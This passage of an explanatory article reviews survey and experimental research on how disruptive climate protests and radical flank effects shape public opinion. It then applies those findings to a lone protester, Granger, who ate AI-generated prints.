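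Common Dreams took this result to show that such protests "broadly decrease support" for addressing climate change. That claim is too strong, because people are bad at judging what has changed their minds. People who are annoyed by a protest, or who never supported the cause, can easily answer that it lowered their support even if it didn't. The question also combined protests that damage art with protests that cause traffic jams, so the answers don't show which annoyed people more.

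Patterson and Mann ran a better test in the same survey. They asked half the respondents about the protests and then whether fossil fuels endanger public health, and asked the other half in the reverse order. If thinking about the protests had put people off the cause, the first half should have been less likely to agree that fossil fuels are a danger, but the two halves did not differ significantly. The test was narrow, since someone can accept that fossil fuels are harmful and still oppose doing much about them.

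In a second survey, of 1,025 people, respondents gave similar answers whether they read about activists "damaging" art or "pretending to damage" it. This suggests that real damage may not reduce public support for a protester like Granger much more than fake damage would. But the respondents were thinking about museum paintings and blocked roads, not about an artist harmed by the protest.

The tactic was also unpopular in Britain, where respondents to a YouGov poll of 2,048 people judged throwing food at paintings the least justifiable of 15 kinds of climate protest, according to the University of Bristol.

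Mannoni's study is the most useful here because it concerns only art and measures behaviour as well as opinions. In August and September 2024 she surveyed 1,004 Italians. A randomly chosen group read a real 173-word news report, with a photograph, about activists throwing soup at the *Mona Lisa*, and the rest read nothing. She then asked everyone about climate change, how they would vote and whether they would join a protest. Finally, participants could keep a one-euro bonus or give it to an environmental organisation.

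More than four in five of those who read the report disapproved of the tactic. This evidently didn't turn them against the environment, since they were about as worried about the climate as people who hadn't read it, and about as likely to vote for green parties or give away the euro. Altogether, 235 people, roughly a quarter of the sample, gave it away.

Mannoni's study could detect only medium or large effects, so a small backlash is still possible. She also suggests that Italians had seen so many of these protests that they had already made up their minds. Readers who endorsed the tactic, or weren't sure about it, were more worried about the climate and more willing to join a protest than the group that read nothing. She thinks the protests may therefore energise sympathisers. A simpler explanation is that people who approve of climate protests were more worried to begin with.

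### How an unpopular protest can help its allies

People can dislike a protester and still move closer to the protester's side. Researchers call one version of this the radical flank effect, a term the sociologist Herbert Haines coined in 1984 while studying the American civil rights movement. Suppose a woman considers Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rather extreme. Then she sees Just Stop Oil activists stop traffic by climbing onto the gantries above a motorway. She is furious with them, but Friends of the Earth now seems reasonable by comparison. The effect can also go the other way if she lumps the two groups together and decides that all environmentalists are a nuisance.

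The research group Social Change Lab looked for this effect in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth.

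Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab wrote in Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support the charity. The survey doesn't quite establish that, because people who followed climate news closely that week could have heard more about both groups. Awareness of Just Stop Oil had no clear link with support for climate policies, and the slight trend was negative. Social Change Lab warns that throwing soup at paintings might work differently from blocking a road.

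The preprint on extreme tactics found no benefit for a more moderate group. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which the University of Hamburg article summarises, concludes that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence.

In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from several years of German news by how favourable they were to Fridays for Future. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment rose by 7% on left-leaning news sites and fell by 5% on right-leaning ones. Over longer periods, these patterns disappeared, and on left-leaning sites heavy coverage of Last Generation seems to have slowed the growth in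 support for Fridays for Future.

These shifts in the comments might mean that different readers were commenting, not that anyone had changed their mind. Even so, the split between left and right would explain why researchers who average everyone together often find little effect.

### What carries over to Granger

Nobody appears to have measured how Granger's protest affected opinion, so any conclusion about its effect has to come from these climate studies. They cover organised campaigns that repeated their actions, made public demands and usually chose well-known targets. Granger acted alone and only once, and, as Quintyne pointed out, made no clear demands.

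The finding most likely to apply to Granger's protest is that people think less of a protester who does something extreme. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that the negative results come mostly from experiments in which people react to an unfamiliar group for the first time. That is a weakness in research on Just Stop Oil, which most British people already knew. But the experiments resemble Granger's case, because almost everyone who read about him was hearing of him for the first time, and most will not hear of him again.

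People might have reacted more harshly to Granger than to the soup, because he hurt an identifiable person and the pictures were about that person's illness. The reaction might also have been milder, because according to Feinberg, protesters lose support when observers see their actions as immoral, and people who think AI pictures have little value may not have thought Granger did much wrong. Both reactions appeared online, and nobody knows which was more common.

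The protest's effect on opinions about AI art is harder to judge. The climate studies on balance suggest little or no effect on support for the cause, but climate change is an old political argument on which many people have firm views. Opinions about AI art are newer and may be easier to change, in either direction.

A radical flank effect depends on people comparing a radical group with a moderate one. On campus, the student senators could have been the moderate group, since asking a department to review its policy seems mild compared with eating an exhibit. But Granger had come to their meeting to argue for stronger rules, which made it harder to see them as separate from him.

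Elsewhere, the moderates would be the artists who sue AI companies or sign petitions. HENI reported on Granger and then immediately on a petition that about 4,000 people signed in 2025, asking Christie's to cancel an auction of AI art. A reader who thought Granger had gone too far might have found the petition sensible by comparison. The petition had a clear demand and harmed nobody, but Christie's still held the auction, which made $728,784 in sales.

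Granger may not have needed to persuade the public. Feinberg and his co-authors accept that extreme protest can put pressure on institutions even while it loses public support, and the art department published a policy the month after the protest. Mannoni notes that climate activists who target art are often trying to reach governments more than the public. By that standard, a protest can succeed even if most people disapprove of it, as long as the institution gives the protester something he wanted.

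A researcher could still test the effect on opinion at fairly low cost. One group would read about Granger eating the prints, another would read about him standing beside them with a sign, and a third would read nothing. All three would say what they thought of Granger, of AI pictures in galleries and of paying artists whose work is used to train AI. A fourth group could read a version in which Dwyer had agreed to the performance, which would show how much of the reaction depends on consent.
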